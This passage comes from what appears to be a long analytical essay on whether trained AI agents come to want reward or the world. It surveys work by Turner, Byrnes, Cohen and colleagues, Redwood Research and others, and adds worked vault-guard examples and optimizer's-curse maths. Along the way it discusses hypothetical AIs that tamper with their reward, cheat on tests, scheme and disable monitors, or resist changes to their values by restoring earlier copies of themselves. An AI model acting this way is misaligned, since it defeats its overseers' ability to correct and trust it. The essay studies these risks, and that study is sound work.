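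Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches for plans will have a coherent objective. They think this is reasonable but are not sure that search is either necessary or sufficient for having one. They also say that researchers understand very little about when learning algorithms produce mesa-optimisers. So their framework describes possible outcomes of training, but we need a further argument to establish which goals are likely.

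### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is probably not among the main things a trained agent wants. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A human reward optimiser would choose the reward that comes from eating pizza over the pizza itself.

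His argument starts from what reward does inside a learning algorithm. In a simple policy-gradient method, which is the kind of training he has in mind, the algorithm adjusts the agent's settings θ after each action by

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | o).

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observing o, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | o) is the change in the agent's settings that would make that action more likely. The reward r and a small constant α determine how far the settings move in that direction. The reward is a multiplier in the update, and the agent may never observe it or have any concept of it.

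The effect of a reward update depends on what the agent was thinking about at the time. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash and cans, so the update strengthens its tendency to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. If the robot had no thoughts about reward, the update does not create them. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may well become more interested in reward, but most of the thoughts that lead to pizza are about friends, shops and wallets.

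Suppose the robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", to avoid the word's pleasant associations. The reward from pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again. A robot that cares about trash has a reason to avoid that, since a robot devoted to button-pressing would leave the trash where it is. A realistic agent refuses to rewrite its utility function for the same reason.

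A common objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would predict that people's goal is to pass on their genes, since evolution selected humans for doing so, yet few people have that goal. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

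Under certain conditions, some reinforcement learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, even if that reward comes from tampering. The theorems that prove this seem to support the view that training produces agents that want reward. But Turner points out that the agent would have to explore so thoroughly that, if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, it would travel there to take it. Real agents don't try everything, partly because some of the things they could try would destroy them.

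A calculation for the vault shows how much exploration matters. Suppose guarding earns an average reward of 0.8 and tampering earns 1, and the guard tampers with probability p. For a simple two-action policy, the average push towards tampering is proportional to

p · (1 − p) · (1 − 0.8).

This is 0.05 if p is 0.5, but about 0.0000002 if p is one in a million. The push always favours tampering, so the theorems hold for unlimited training. But a guard that almost never tries tampering gets almost no push towards it, and the owner may stop training long before tampering becomes likely.

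Turner's case is therefore strongest for an agent that learns to do its task before it can tamper or think about reward. He advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do to the AI. He accepted from the start that capable agents would probably acquire a weaker, secondary desire for reward, and in 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. More importantly, he conceded in 2025 that a language model can already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because it has read so much human writing. Training on human feedback might then strengthen those thoughts. If such a model tampers once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a million, training pushes it towards tampering about ten thousand times more strongly.

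### Shard theory and the diamond

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope and others, extends this picture into an account of how values form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, active in certain contexts. It forms around the concepts that were active when reward arrived, and reward strengthens it whenever it helps produce reward. For example, a shard might make someone want pretzels when she is near a bag of them but have no effect otherwise. On this account, an agent's values are a collection of shards, which can favor different actions.

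In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tells a detailed story in which ordinary training produces an AI that values diamonds. He stresses that he invented the details and that the story is not his best guess about how advanced AI will arrive. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, so the story counts as a success if the AI makes a lot of diamonds, even if it also kills everyone.

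The designers first train a large network to predict images, text and other data, which gives it a concept of a diamond before it has any goal. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the designers reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Turner expects that the easiest change to the network will be something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it", because the network already represents diamonds.

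The same training might instead teach the robot to approach gems or shiny things. The designers therefore replace the diamond with other objects, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching them. They could also examine the network's internal activity and arrange the scenes so that only its diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the others. At this stage the robot doesn't know it is in training, so it cannot pretend to like diamonds to protect some other goal.

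The tasks then get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess, but every reward still comes with a diamond. Mazes might also strengthen a tendency to solve mazes, and chess a tendency to win games, but every task strengthens the diamond shard. Training also favors keeping the network's original concept of a diamond as it learns more, because that concept continues to guide successful decisions. To make the robot more ambitious, the designers reward it for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds, which yields 2.5 on average, to a certainty of two.

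Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to predict how future updates will change its values. Since it mainly wants diamonds, it avoids updates that would make it want something else, for example by restoring an earlier copy of itself if its values start to drift. It still has other shards, including weaker ones for reward and human approval, and they sometimes conflict. Its shard for looking at diamonds might make it stay near one and miss the chance to acquire a hundred elsewhere. If it got the hundred first, it could have more diamonds and also spend more time looking at them, so it reorganises itself around a consistent set of goals in which diamonds dominate.

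Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the story would fail well before its end. He argues that approaching diamonds doesn't require much intelligence, so to make the robot think, the designers have to give it problems that reward understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and this will produce internal goals that have little to do with diamonds. He also expects any diamond-like goal to come with many related ones, such as a liking for glitter, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to a diamond regardless of how many there are.

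Turner's list of the final AI's values includes being near diamonds and seeing them, so he and Soares agree that training would produce a mixture of values. They disagree about what happens when the AI reflects on that mixture. Soares argues that the outcome depends heavily on how the AI resolves its conflicts, and that the strongest impulse need not win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but side with the unease after thinking it over. So even if the designers know that the diamond shard is the strongest, they can't conclude that it will survive the AI's reflection.

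This seems to me a serious gap if the aim is to build a maximiser, because something other than a diamond may best satisfy a mixture of goals that is mostly about diamonds.

It matters less for Turner's stated aim, which is only for the AI to make a great many diamonds. Soares's remaining objection is that this is easier than the original problem of how to aim a mind at one definite target. Turner accepts that the problems differ and considers a pure diamond maximiser unnatural to build.

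A commenter on Turner's story questions its assumption that the diamond shard forms early and then crowds out its rivals. This requires training to build on whatever already works, but each update strengthens every part of the network that would have contributed to the right action. The commenter suggests that in very large networks, training may promote all the hypotheses that fit the data, so forming early would matter little.

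The story also has the problem of labels, because the designers will reward the robot for approaching any fake good enough to fool them. Turner relies on "diamond" being an easier concept for the network to use than "looks like a diamond to the trainers". That is plausible after training on human data, but the rewards themselves can't ensure it.

### A planner with an editor

Turner's essay concerns agents that may or may not learn to plan, while Byrnes considers agents designed to plan, which he thinks is closer to how the human brain works. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he describes such a system as a planner with desires, plus a "little demon" that edits those desires. The planner predicts the results of its actions and chooses the most desirable plan. The demon is a simple learning process that compares how much the planner desired a situation with the reward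 that followed. If the planner gave a situation 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever seems responsible.

The demon uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting whichever concepts the planner has in mind when the surprise occurs, without understanding the world or knowing what the desires mean. Unlike Everitt and Hutter's current-RF agent, the planner can't evaluate what reward an imagined situation would bring, so it has only its learned desires to go by. The combined system tends towards higher reward, but the planner inside it pursues whatever the demon has made desirable.

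The planner may come to understand this arrangement and form desires about reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, in which the planner cares only about reward. He thinks nearly everyone has something like the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. In his view, whether an AI would acquire either depends on how the demon assigns credit.

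Timing is one reason to doubt that the demon would credit the reward signal. If it mostly credits concepts that were active slightly before the surprise, the reward signal arrives too late. The sight of the diamond in the morning comes before the reward, so it would get the credit.

Another is that the demon only acts when reward is surprising, so a concept that already predicts the reward keeps the credit. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". A child learns that candy predicts certain rewards, and years later learns that certain signals in her brain predict them too. By then candy already predicts the reward, so the reward isn't surprising and the demon doesn't make the brain signals desirable.

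Suppose that each morning the demon closes half the gap between the predicted reward and the actual reward of 1, and divides the change equally among the concepts in the planner's mind. If the planner thinks only about the diamond for the first ten mornings, the diamond's predicted value rises to 0.999. If the planner then learns about the reward register and thinks about both, the register can gain only about 0.0005. If the planner had known about both from the beginning, each would have ended up with 0.5.

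This protection lasts only as long as the diamond and the reward occur together. If the diamond is gone one morning and the guard gets a reward while thinking only about the register, the gap is almost 1, and the register's value immediately jumps to about 0.5. A planner that already cares about the diamond would not arrange this deliberately, but it could happen by accident.

Finally, the demon may favour concepts that are simple functions of the senses over ones that require abstract understanding, though Byrnes is unsure how this works in the brain. This preference would make a desire for reward less likely if the planner's concept of reward comes only from abstract reasoning. But it would also favour "the camera shows a bright stone" over "the diamond is in the vault", so a guard that doesn't want reward could still be satisfied by a photograph of the diamond.

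Byrnes concludes that a robot might or might not want to seize a remote control that delivers its reward. He suggests that designers could find the concept of reward in the planner's world model and fix its desirability at neutral, but they would need far better tools for reading networks. He also expects the planner to sabotage the demon by default, whatever the planner wants, because the demon could edit those wants. A planner that had come to approve of the editing would be an exception.

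### The message and what it reports

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their agent learns its goal from reward, so it cannot learn from ordinary nights in the vault whether the reward depends on the diamond or is just the number that arrives through the cable.

An agent that plans well will therefore consider an experiment, such as altering the number in the cable. Suppose this takes a night, during which the unguarded diamond has its usual 0.5 chance of surviving, and that each night's delay multiplies utility by 0.9. Guarding for ever is worth 8. If the reward is just the number that arrives, tampering is worth 10. If the reward really depends on the diamond, the agent expects to go back to guarding after one night, so the experiment is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7.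 The experiment is worth trying if the agent gives a probability above 0.13 to the hypothesis that the reward is just the number. With a multiplier of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.015.

The experiment can have only one result. If the agent sets the number to 1 and receives a 1 while the shelf is empty, the hypothesis about the diamond has made a false prediction. The rival hypothesis cannot fail this way, because the number that arrives is all the agent ever receives. The agent will then go on controlling the number.

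The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
- It does not begin with a strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the signal.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
- With a wide enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
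- It can probably beat less capable agents in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four lead to the experiment, and the last two lead from there to lasting control of the reward against people who might interfere. Writing for a general audience in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The paper also considers ways to avoid the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people, and raises concerns about them.

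Turner's essay appeared in July 2022, a month before the journal issue that carried the paper, so he did not write it as a reply. But it challenges the step from modelling reward to wanting it. A guard that wants the diamond can imagine the experiment, correctly predict that the number will be 1, and regard this as a fact about cables. It need not revise its goal, because it was not using reward to learn what its goal was. One of Turner's defenders compares the guard to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about.

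Cohen has answered that the agent's deeper reasons do not matter, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wants to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. An agent that does well at a long series of unfamiliar video games must work out from the reward what counts as success in each one and then pursue it, which amounts to choosing actions for their predicted reward.

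His critics reply that a person who loves games also uses the score to learn the rules, but does not want a score from hacking the console. She pursues the score she would have got without cheating, which matches the actual score whenever she plays honestly. An agent that hacked the console would stop playing, so doing well at games does not by itself show that an agent maximises reward.

The disagreement depends partly on where an agent's goal comes from. If the agent has to infer a new task from the rewards it is receiving, as Cohen and his colleagues assume, it has to treat reward as evidence of what to do, and that evidence can't rule out that the goal is the reward signal itself. If training has already fixed the agent's goals in the network's weights, later rewards are just events that it can predict. An agent could also bring stable goals to a task and learn the details from feedback.

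### Several motives for the same behaviour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a behavioural selection model that covers several of these possibilities. It treats an AI as containing "cognitive patterns", parts of its thinking that influence its actions. Training keeps some patterns and discards others according to the actions they produce. To predict what will drive a trained AI, one asks which patterns produce actions that cause training to keep them.

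The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of agents that are good at surviving training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. Schemers want something else in the long run and seek influence because it will help them get it. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that produces the answers a test expects. If one course of action gives an agent the best chance of surviving training, the ideal version of each kind will take it, and all three will cheat when cheating is rewarded.

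Schemers, reward-seekers and kludges would act differently after training. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it once it had enough power to benefit. A reward-seeker might look for entirely new ways to get a high score. A kludge would be less likely to carry out an unprecedented plan, because its aims are tuned to the situations it met in training. So to predict what an AI that cheats on a test will do later, we need to know why it cheated.

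Behaviour in training cannot settle which kind of agent emerges, so we need other evidence, such as how easily a network can learn each motive. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler than a long list of habits. But a goal of only doing well on tests may not save the network much, since it still has to learn how to do well on each one. A schemer has to reason from its real goal to the behaviour that training rewards, and training might remove this extra step if it never makes a difference.

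Even the desire for reward can take several forms. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes an AI that wants reward only in its current training episode from one that wants it for a larger "self", such as every copy of the model with the same settings. The second AI has more reason to make long-term plans, although the two may behave alike as long as nothing they do in one episode can affect the next.

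The model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which the follow-up concedes might be the main cause of what AIs want. Soares expects Turner's diamond story to go wrong when the AI reflects in this way. The follow-up also expects AIs to influence one another's motives after training, much as culture has shaped human motives in ways that selection in the ancestral environment does not explain.

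### Offering the guard a counterfeit

Suppose a burglar offers the trained guard a replica in exchange for the diamond. Neither the camera nor the owner will detect the swap, so the guard will certainly get its reward of 1. On another night, the owner announces that she will send no reward, whatever happens. These cases correspond to the two halves of Turner's definition, getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward.

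| What the guard wants | Does it accept the replica? | Does it guard without reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | No | Yes |
| Anything that looks like a diamond | Probably | Only to keep something that looks like one |
| Reward | Yes | It has no reason to |
| Power later on | If accepting helps it gain power | If guarding helps it gain power |
| Nothing in particular (it has habits) | If this resembles what paid off before | If the night resembles those in training |

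Turner would expect a guard with a strong diamond shard to refuse the replica if it knows the stone is fake and only weakly desires reward. Soares would expect the guard's goal to also cover things like glitter, and would not trust it to refuse. On Byrnes's account, a guard with a weak wireheading drive would weigh the reward against the diamond, so its answer could change with the size of the reward. Cohen and his colleagues would expect an advanced guard to accept at least once to learn what its reward depends on, and then to keep accepting.

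According to the behavioural selection model, whether training favours a guard that truly wants the diamond depends largely on whether burglars made such offers during training. If they did, guards that accepted earned 1 and guards that refused earned 0.8 on average, so training would have favoured accepting and put a guard that wanted the diamond at a disadvantage. If nobody ever made such an offer, wanting the diamond worked as well as any other motive, and training did not select against it. Turner's argument is compatible with the selection model, since Turner relies on the agent rarely finding a way to cheat and the model describes what happens when it does.

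Offering an AI reward it hasn't earned is a hard way to test what it wants, because the AI may suspect that the offer comes from its developers. A schemer would then turn it down to keep the developers' trust, and a reward-seeker might turn it down too if it expected a penalty. Researchers have proposed "honest tests", in which developers give an AI real control over its own reward inside a sealed system and tell it that they have done so. An AI that wants only immediate reward should take the maximum if it believes them.

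But a guard that seized the controls would not necessarily want reward. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, points out that an AI with other goals would probably want to control the reward button too, so that no one could use it to change those goals. The owner would learn more from what the guard did next. A guard that wanted reward would set the register to 1 and lose interest in the vault, while one that wanted the diamond might disconnect the register and go back to its post.

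## Will the agent's own planning exploit the errors in its concepts?

A guard that wants the diamond, and would turn down any reward for letting it go, can still lose it through bad planning. The guard scores each plan by what its model predicts, and some of those scores will be too high. If it compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, it will tend to pick one it has overrated. This can happen without any tampering, and judging plans by the current model doesn't prevent it, because the errors are already in that model.

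Suppose again that the guard's model overrates the photograph because it wrongly predicts that the picture will scare off thieves. An agent that only thinks about guarding will never act on that mistake, but one that considers everything it could do in a night will come across it and many others, and will act on whichever one most inflates its rating of a plan.

### The best of a million plans

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose every plan is really worth 0, and each score contains an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the plan with the highest score is the one with the highest error, so its score is probably too high.

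| Number of plans | Average score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0 |

The figures for up to ten plans are Smith and Winkler's. The others come from a formula that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give for the average maximum of n draws:

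(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

The winning score grows slowly with the number of plans, but a planner can quickly have very many to compare. Ten successive decisions with four options each give about a million possible plans.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not depend on normal or independent errors. Let A be the plan with the highest score and B the plan that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's error (its score minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, because B is the best plan whatever the scores turn out to be. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

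The curse is weaker when some plans are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values were equally spaced. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbours, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and with a gap of two it falls to 0.21. They originally published 0.22 and 0.05 for these cases, but *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported an error in their simulation, so clear differences between options reduce disappointment less than they first thought.

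Errors that affect every plan's score equally also do less harm. If the guard overestimates how many thieves are around, it may score every plan wrongly and still choose the right one.

### When more search makes the outcome worse

A plan can fall short of its score and still be good. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with the same normal distribution as the errors. On average, half of any high score is then true value and half is error. The highest-scoring of a thousand plans scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3, while the highest-scoring of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The agent with more plans is more disappointed but gets a better result. Its choice is very unlikely to be the best plan of the million, just as the tallest basketball player is not the best one, an example from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Higher-scoring plans are still better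 on average, as taller players are.

The strength of this reassurance depends on how often very large errors occur. The table gives the average largest error for three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution of errors | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a hard limit | 1.42 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.87 |
| Laplace, with more extreme values | 1.58 | 4.80 | 9.69 |

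The shape of the error distribution hardly matters with ten plans but matters a great deal with a million. Some distributions are much worse than these. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls off like 1/x³, considering a thousand times as many plans makes the largest error about ten times as large.

Learned concepts may well have errors of this sort, since a concept can work well on familiar cases and fail completely on a strange one. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 contains some feature that adds 50 to its score and nothing to its value. The best-scoring of a thousand plans will almost always be an ordinary one, worth about 2.3 as before. But a million plans will include about ten with the misleading feature. The agent will choose one of those, with a score of about 52 and a value of only about 1.1, less than half the value of the plan it would usually choose from a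 thousand.

In the vault, the scores are probabilities, so no plan can score above 1, which limits how large an error can be. That limit does not protect the diamond, because a worthless plan that scores 1 still ranks above guarding the diamond, which scores 0.8.

### Distrusting high scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior estimate of what such plans are usually worth. If true values vary around 0 with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the expected value of a plan with score x is

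x · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

An agent that uses the right variances and chooses by these corrected values should not expect to be disappointed. If all the scores are equally reliable, the correction changes the values the agent expects without changing its choice. If some scores are less reliable than others, the correction can change the choice too. Suppose τ² is 1, guarding scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and an elaborate scheme involving magnets scores 5 with an error variance of 9. The corrected values are 1.5 for guarding and 0.5 for the magnets, so the agent chooses guarding.

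Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from. One answer is to learn them from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar article published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the spread of scores across many options to help estimate how much the true values vary.

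But the prior is also part of the agent's model, and a wide search will find where it is wrong. The remedy therefore works to the extent that the agent knows how its own judgement fails. In the earlier example, a plan scored 52 because of a misleading feature. An agent that assumes all its errors are normal will halve the score to 26 and still choose that plan. An agent that knows about the misleading feature will see that no ordinary plan could score 52, value this one at about 1, and choose the best ordinary plan, worth about 3.4.

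Ben-Haim's alternative doesn't need a prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value. For each plan, it works out how much the score could overstate the plan's value before the plan missed that minimum, then divides this margin by the plan's typical error. It picks the plan with the largest result. If the minimum is 1, guarding gets (3 − 1)/1 = 2 and the magnets get (5 − 1)/3, or about 1.3, so the agent chooses guarding. If the minimum is 2.5, the results are 0.5 and about 0.8, so it chooses the magnets. A higher minimum can therefore lead the agent back to the unreliable plan. The agent also still has to know which of its scores are unreliable.

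### Wanting a score and wanting a diamond

Turner accepts that any agent that chooses between plans will suffer from the optimizer's curse to some degree, but he argues that one common design makes it far worse than it has to be.

In that design, a grader scores plans and a planner looks for plans that the grader will score highly. The grader might be a model of a clever person estimating how many diamonds a plan will produce. Turner calls a planner a grader-optimiser if it wants the high score for its own sake. Such a planner has no particular interest in diamonds, so it will look for a misleading plan if that would score higher than an honest one. It can do this without tampering with the grader. The problem would remain even if the score were the rating that Albert Einstein would have given the plan after thinking it over, which nobody can now change.

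Turner illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work, so he has a reason to find out what fools her. The other cares about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that he will be distracted later and walks off to ask someone about the maths homework. He compares his options as he goes, but he isn't aiming for a high rating.

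The earlier remedy of judging plans by one's present evaluation does not help the first child, because he is already using his present model of his mother and wants plans that this model will rate highly. Turner raises the same worry about approval-directed agents. He expects little trouble if the agent has only a few simple actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of text, a clever agent may find text that wins approval for bad reasons. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a planner of equal ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are his personal estimates, not backed by a proof or an experiment.

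Three plans for the vault show what the distinction achieves.

| Plan | True chance that the diamond stays | Chance according to the agent's model | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A scheme worded to mislead the grader | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A scheme with a flaw that nobody has noticed | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The grader-optimiser picks the misleading scheme even though it knows that the diamond will probably disappear. An agent that wants the diamond rejects the scheme for that reason. But if this agent considers the scheme with the unnoticed flaw, it will choose that scheme over guarding the diamond. Turner therefore needs a reason to think that such an agent will rarely be misled by errors in its own model.

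### Why values might not have to be foolproof

Turner's reason draws on shard theory's account of values. Someone's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for candy when she sees it or salivating when she hears the word. She would still like candy if she lost a few of them. Her values also don't have to work well in every situation, as long as she avoids the situations where they fail. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. He can stay away if he knows this about himself and isn't already there.

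Turner also doubts that a sensible agent would rank every possible plan. He sketches a planner that starts with the plan of doing nothing, thinks of five possible changes, adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. It never considers most of the plans that would fool it.

His most important claim is that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will avoid looking for them. Suppose the guard could spend the evening imagining a brilliant swindler in such detail that the imagined swindler talks it into a terrible plan, which it would then give an enormous score. Before it starts, the guard can predict that doing so would get it fooled and lose the diamond. It therefore gives a low score to thinking about the swindler and spends the evening thinking about locks instead. The guard is applying the present-model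 rule to the choice of what to think about.

The argument is convincing for dangers the agent can recognise in advance, but less so for a scheme with an unnoticed flaw, which looks like any other scheme until it fails. In a private exchange that Turner published, a correspondent imagines the hard-working child reading popular neuroscience, deciding that surgery would make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agrees this could happen, but says the child did not go looking for the mistake. He also concedes that one shard can mislead another. For example, a luxury shard might gain an altruism shard's support for buying a golden laptop by emphasising that the purchase will stimulate the economy.

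A commenter doubts that capable agents will go on planning in this modest way. If the child moves to a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and nobody makes him attend lessons, his school habits will be of little use. To keep working hard, he has to recognise that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal, and search for ways to achieve it there. The commenter expects a very intelligent AI to do this with all of its values and combine them into something it can maximise, and the curse would then apply in full. One of Turner's defenders replies that the child's existing values would still have to guide that process, and that few people who grow up kind abandon their kindness for a theory. That is some evidence about people, but none of them has been able to redesign their own mind.

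### How pure does a diamond have to be?

Another critic imagines an AI that values diamonds and tries to make its factories more efficient. It finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. Across a fleet of factories, even a 0.001% improvement is worth a lot, so the AI thinks hard about how much impurity a diamond may contain. The critic says this looks like a search for errors in the concept of a diamond, and that the AI would have to defend the concept against its own plans. If so, an agent with values has the same problem as a grader-optimiser.

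Turner replies that the AI with values may stumble on such an error but wants to avoid it, while the grader-optimiser seeks it out. His defender adds that an AI that wants diamonds will have a reason to look for less doubtful savings, and to worry that relaxing its standards today could lead it to fill the universe with something other than diamonds. The defender guesses, with low confidence, that the AI would accept roughly the level of impurity it had in mind when it first formed the concept.

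Whether that is enough depends on how the AI handles its doubt. Suppose a new process makes 3% more stones, but they are impure. An AI that only checks whether its concept covers the impure stones, and finds that it does, will score the process at 1.03 times the present output and switch. An AI that also multiplies by its probability that the new stones are diamonds may decide differently. If it is 95% sure, the score is 1.03 × 0.95, or about 0.98, and it keeps the old process. If it is 99% sure, the score is about 1.02 and it switches.

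Many small changes can still add up to a large one. After fifty changes, each with an independent 1% risk, the factories will make more than four times as many stones, but there will be only a 61% chance that the stones are diamonds. An AI that maximises the expected number of diamonds will accept this trade-off, but the owner might not.

Whether the AI has reason to correct an error depends on whose standard the error violates. If the AI predicts that a machine will produce a thousand stones and the machine produces none, the AI has failed by its own standard and has a strong reason to prevent that. But if its concept of a diamond is broader than the owner's, it can get exactly what it wants while she gets impure stones. Reflection protects the AI from fooling itself, but it protects the owner only if the AI treats its concept as a possibly mistaken version of hers.

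Turner considers a version of this point and says it is not the optimizer's curse. He says that a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. This correctly describes what the child wants, but if the child chooses the parent's drinks from a very long menu, the choices could still suit the parent badly.

### Is a value just another grader?

The same critic points out that Turner's sketch of a planner contains a function that scores predicted consequences and a loop that keeps changing the plan to raise the score, which sounds like a grader and a planner. In the critic's version of the comparison, the agent with values uses its world model to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, while the grader-optimiser uses its own to predict the grader's score for the plan. Both then choose plans by the predicted number. The grader-optimiser could still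 make plenty of diamonds if the grader is good at detecting tricks.

Turner admits that he has no satisfactory definition separating the two. His best answer is that the scoring function is only part of the agent, and that the agent's source of ideas matters as much. A businesswoman and an animal-welfare activist judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years pursuing something different. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will tend to think of ways to make diamonds, and one rewarded for high scores will tend to think about the grader.

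This suggests that the label matters less than how many plans the agent considers and how often they are misleading. If a fraction q of the plans that come to mind would fool the agent, the chance that at least one of n plans does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Source of plans | Misleading plans | Plans considered | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
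| Neutral | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Avoids suspicious lines of thought | 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Has practised fooling the grader | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

These fractions are invented, but they show that Turner and his critics can both be right. An agent that steers away from misleading plans can search far more widely before finding one than an agent that has practised finding them, which needs only a short search. But a wide enough search will turn up a misleading plan however good the agent is at avoiding them, and its only protection then is to doubt a score that looks too good.

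The critic's remaining argument is that trainers need to evaluate plans accurately to give an agent the right values, because they have to reward the right behaviour. If they make mistakes, they might produce a child who values difficult challenges instead of hard work, and who signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. The critic thinks that trainers who could evaluate plans well enough to prevent this would also have a grader that was hard to fool, so agents with values would have no clear advantage.

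Turner's defender replies that a grader-optimiser needs its training to succeed and its grader to withstand everything the planner can devise, whereas an agent with values needs only the training to succeed. He still considers values the more promising approach, though he agrees that this isn't obvious. The critic leans towards graders when people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can favour plans that help them find out.

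The defender has the stronger argument on one point, which the critic partly concedes. Trainers judge the plans that a learning agent happens to try, and most of these are not attempts to deceive them. A grader that guides a finished planner has to judge the plans most likely to fool it, out of all those the planner can think of. Evaluations accurate enough for training could therefore fail badly when a planner optimizes for them. But this advantage shrinks if the learner is already capable enough to try deceptive plans during training, because training will then reinforce the ones that succeed.

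## Why might instrumental reasoning push an agent toward caring about the world?

An agent reasons instrumentally when it works out what it needs to get something else it wants. Things it wants for their own sake are terminal goals, and things it wants as means are instrumental goals. A guard that wants to protect a diamond needs electricity, working hardware and good information about the people around it, and so does a guard that only wants a high number in its reward register. Nearly every goal depends on the world in this way, so it might seem likely that capable agents will come to care about the world, whatever their training gave them.

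That conclusion runs together four claims:

- An agent with an environmental goal has reason to protect that goal.
- An agent that has hacked its own reward still has to keep its hardware running.
- An agent cannot be competent without a model of the world.
- Things that an agent pursues as means can become things it wants for their own sake.

Only the claim about means and ends describes a way to acquire a new terminal goal.

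### Protecting a goal the agent already has

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. He claimed that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption. His usual example is a robot that wants to win chess games. If someone tries to make it care about checkers too, it will resist, because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues later proved a version of this claim for their realistic agents.

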